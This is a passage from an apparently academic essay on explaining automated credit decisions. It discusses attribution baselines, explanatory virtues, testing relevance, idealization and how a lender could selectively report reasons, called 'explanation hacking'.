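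For the refused applicant, robustness across baselines is more useful for excluding features than for choosing them. Loan purpose and application channel never change a decision, so they drop out of the explanation under every baseline, unless the method credits them for a correlation. But no feature stays in the explanation under every baseline. Even missed payments drop out when the applicant compares herself with an approved friend who also has them.

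### Reporting several results

A lender could report the results of many comparisons instead of choosing one. The lender would approve 748 of the possible combinations of the ten penalties. Missed payments are absent from 66% of these combinations, high card balances from 61%, each 10-point feature from 57% and each 5-point feature from 53%. By this measure, missed payments distinguish the applicant from more of the possible approved applicants than any other feature, but the differences are small.

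These percentages count every combination equally. If a lender instead weighted each combination by how many real applicants have it, the percentages would change. Reporting results for several baselines replaces the choice of a single baseline with a choice of how to weight them. It is most useful when readers see the results separately and can tell which ones depend on the baseline.

### Explanatory virtues

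If some features of explanations are signs of truth, we can choose the better of two explanations without appealing to anyone's interests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call such features explanatory virtues and apply them to research on the internal workings of neural networks. They start from a case in which two teams produced apparently valid but mutually inconsistent explanations of how the same model performed the same task. Researchers need a better way to settle such disputes than personal taste.

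Their virtues include accuracy, simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small change to it improves this score:

$$hv(E) = \log(\text{accuracy of } E) - \text{complexity of } E$$

This doesn't give the applicant a useful list, although it seems to offer an objective way to set the length of an explanation. With coin flips, 27% of possible applicants are refused, so a list can gain at most 1.9 bits in accuracy by making her refusal certain. Naming one feature out of ten takes 3.3 bits, so the best score goes to an explanation that names nothing. The score suits a theory of how the lender decides in general, because accuracy on a thousand past decisions could easily justify the length of the whole points table, but it doesn't suit a letter about one refusal. Changing the penalty for each feature would only bring back the cutoff.

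Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of entities in it, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They note that these measures may rank explanations differently, and that it isn't always clear what counts as one entity. Deciding whether missed payments are one entity or four, for example, is the familiar problem of how to divide the input into features.

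The virtues are better suited to choosing between rival accounts of a mechanism, because those accounts can't both be true. All 25 minimal sufficient sets guarantee the refusal, so the virtues, as signs of truth, give no reason to prefer one set over another.

### Putting relevance to the test

The last of the critic's four claims is the weakest, because we can check claims about relevance against the model and find some of them false. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, accept that an explanation's success depends on people's aims and interests, but they still require explanations built on the outputs of attribution methods to yield predictions that could fail.

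Boge and Mosig use a measure of explanatory power from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach. For a hypothesis $h$ and a piece of evidence $e$, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(e, h) = \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h \mid \neg e)}{P(h \mid e) + P(h \mid \neg e)}$$

The measure runs from −1, when $h$ perfectly explains the absence of $e$, to 1, when $h$ perfectly explains $e$. All the probabilities are conditional on earlier evidence.

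Suppose one person claims that the lender penalizes a recent move, and another claims that it penalizes a new telephone number. We can decide between the claims by recording a move without ticking the telephone box. The score rises, and this rise has a value of 1 for the first claim and −1 for the second. The box is therefore irrelevant to the score, even if someone chose a method that gave it credit.

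The other settings marked R in the table allow similar tests. Changing only the loan purpose shows that it contributes nothing to the decision when the lender combines it with a recent move. Running the model with a different ethnicity shows whether ethnicity matters, even though the candidate cannot change it. Changing the rare application channel does not reverse the applicant's refusal. Settings affect which features an explanation lists, but not whether the model responds to them. Attributions therefore differ from Kitcher and Salmon's invented relevance relations, which no experiment could refute.

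Some choices can't be tested this way. A letter that lists the four largest penalties and a letter that lists "no savings account" in place of "short employment" both give sufficient reasons, and no experiment on the lender's program can show that only one is right. The same is true of two baselines that answer different questions. People's interests can therefore determine which question is asked and which relevant factors are reported, but not which factors are relevant, because that can be tested.

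Explanations are also harder to test when they concern the world rather than the model. Boge and Mosig describe how the British navy gave its sailors lemons to prevent scurvy after a trial showed that they worked. Unexplained failures continued for more than a century, partly because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or used West Indian limes instead. Once scientists identified vitamin C, they learned that "citrus juice" was the wrong variable. A model trained on the early trial might have given lemons a large attribution, and no test of the model would have revealed the mistake.

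### Two threats to objectivity

In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) distinguishes a mostly harmless dependence on context from a radical kind in which the context also decides what counts as an acceptable answer. He considers someone who asks which inputs close to her own would have led to a different decision. She may choose what "close" means, and Páez points out that there is no principled way to choose a distance measure. But the answer must still depend on where the model's decisions change. If a lender replied with an unrelated fact, such as her telephone number, it would not answer her question under any sensible distance measure.

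This supports the view that most of the settings for attributions are harmless. Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson, who proposed "explanatory pragmatism" for medical AI in 2022, similarly make explainability relative to an audience and a purpose. Their position is attractive partly because it exposes disagreements about what an explanation is for. If a lender wants to justify a refusal and the applicant wants to reverse it, they can disagree about which reasons belong in the refusal letter without disagreeing about the model. Their purposes determine what the letter should cover but not whether its claims about the model are true.

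Räz thinks objectivity is also threatened because explanations must omit or distort things for people to grasp them. He accepts that science does this all the time but wants the distortions labelled. Following Strevens, Sullivan (2024) argues in *SIDEs* that an idealization may distort only factors that make no difference. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores interactions between particles, which hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature. By contrast, a Dutch health institute's pollution model let nitrogen from roads travel only 5 kilometres but nitrogen from farms much further. The 5-kilometre limit simplified the computation but overstated the farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later removed it.

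By Sullivan's standard, a lender can leave the two 2-point features out of an explanation of the refusal without distorting anything. It can't do the same with the 5-point features, because they can affect the decision and the applicant may need to change some of them. A letter that presents them as irrelevant for brevity is more like the pollution model than the gas law.

### Explanation hacking

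Someone with something to hide can misuse settings that are harmless when used honestly. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this danger explanation hacking. They are particularly concerned about recourse explanations, which tell people what to change to get a different decision. Páez reports that they consider it ethically preferable to help people understand a decision.

Suppose the lender prefers not to mention short employment, perhaps because people from a protected group change jobs more often. It can avoid doing so, without lying or using an unusual method, by choosing which of the smallest minimal sufficient sets to report. Four of the nine leave out short employment, including the one that lists missed payments, high card balances, short credit history and no savings account. The letter would be true, sufficient and as short as possible, and an honest lender could have produced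 the same letter by breaking the tie at random.

The lender can't use the tie-break to hide missed payments or high card balances, because both belong to all nine of the smallest sets. If it may report any of the 25 minimal sets, however, it can hide any single feature. A convention that requires a smallest set therefore stops the lender from hiding the two largest penalties, but still lets it hide short employment.

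Even the choice of which question an explanation answers can serve the lender. Räz warns that explaining a decision by contrasting inputs takes the model for granted. An applicant who learns which changes would have got her approved may never ask whether the lender should penalize short employment at all, or whether it should use a model that nobody can inspect.

Requiring lenders to disclose their settings would help a regulator, who could rerun the method with others, but it would help the applicant less. She is unlikely to know what a different baseline or tie-break would have produced, and explaining every alternative would bring back the long list that the letter was supposed to shorten. Räz describes the same dilemma for simplified explanations in general. They mislead people who don't know what is missing, but telling people everything overloads them. He suggests having an expert guide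 the reader through the difference, which works but costs more than a standard letter.

Disclosure also doesn't show how the lender arrived at its settings. A lender that tried all nine sets and chose the most convenient one could truthfully disclose that set. Fixing the settings before any applications arrive would prevent this, as long as an outsider could check the date. But the lender could tamper with the model instead. Sullivan cites work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who hid the most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. Disclosing the settings of either method would not have exposed this, so a regulator also needs access to the model.

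For an ordinary tie, a short disclosure can be enough. The lender's letter could add that short employment carried as many points as short credit history and could have taken its place. The applicant could then ask why the lender left that factor out, without knowing anything about minimal sufficient sets.
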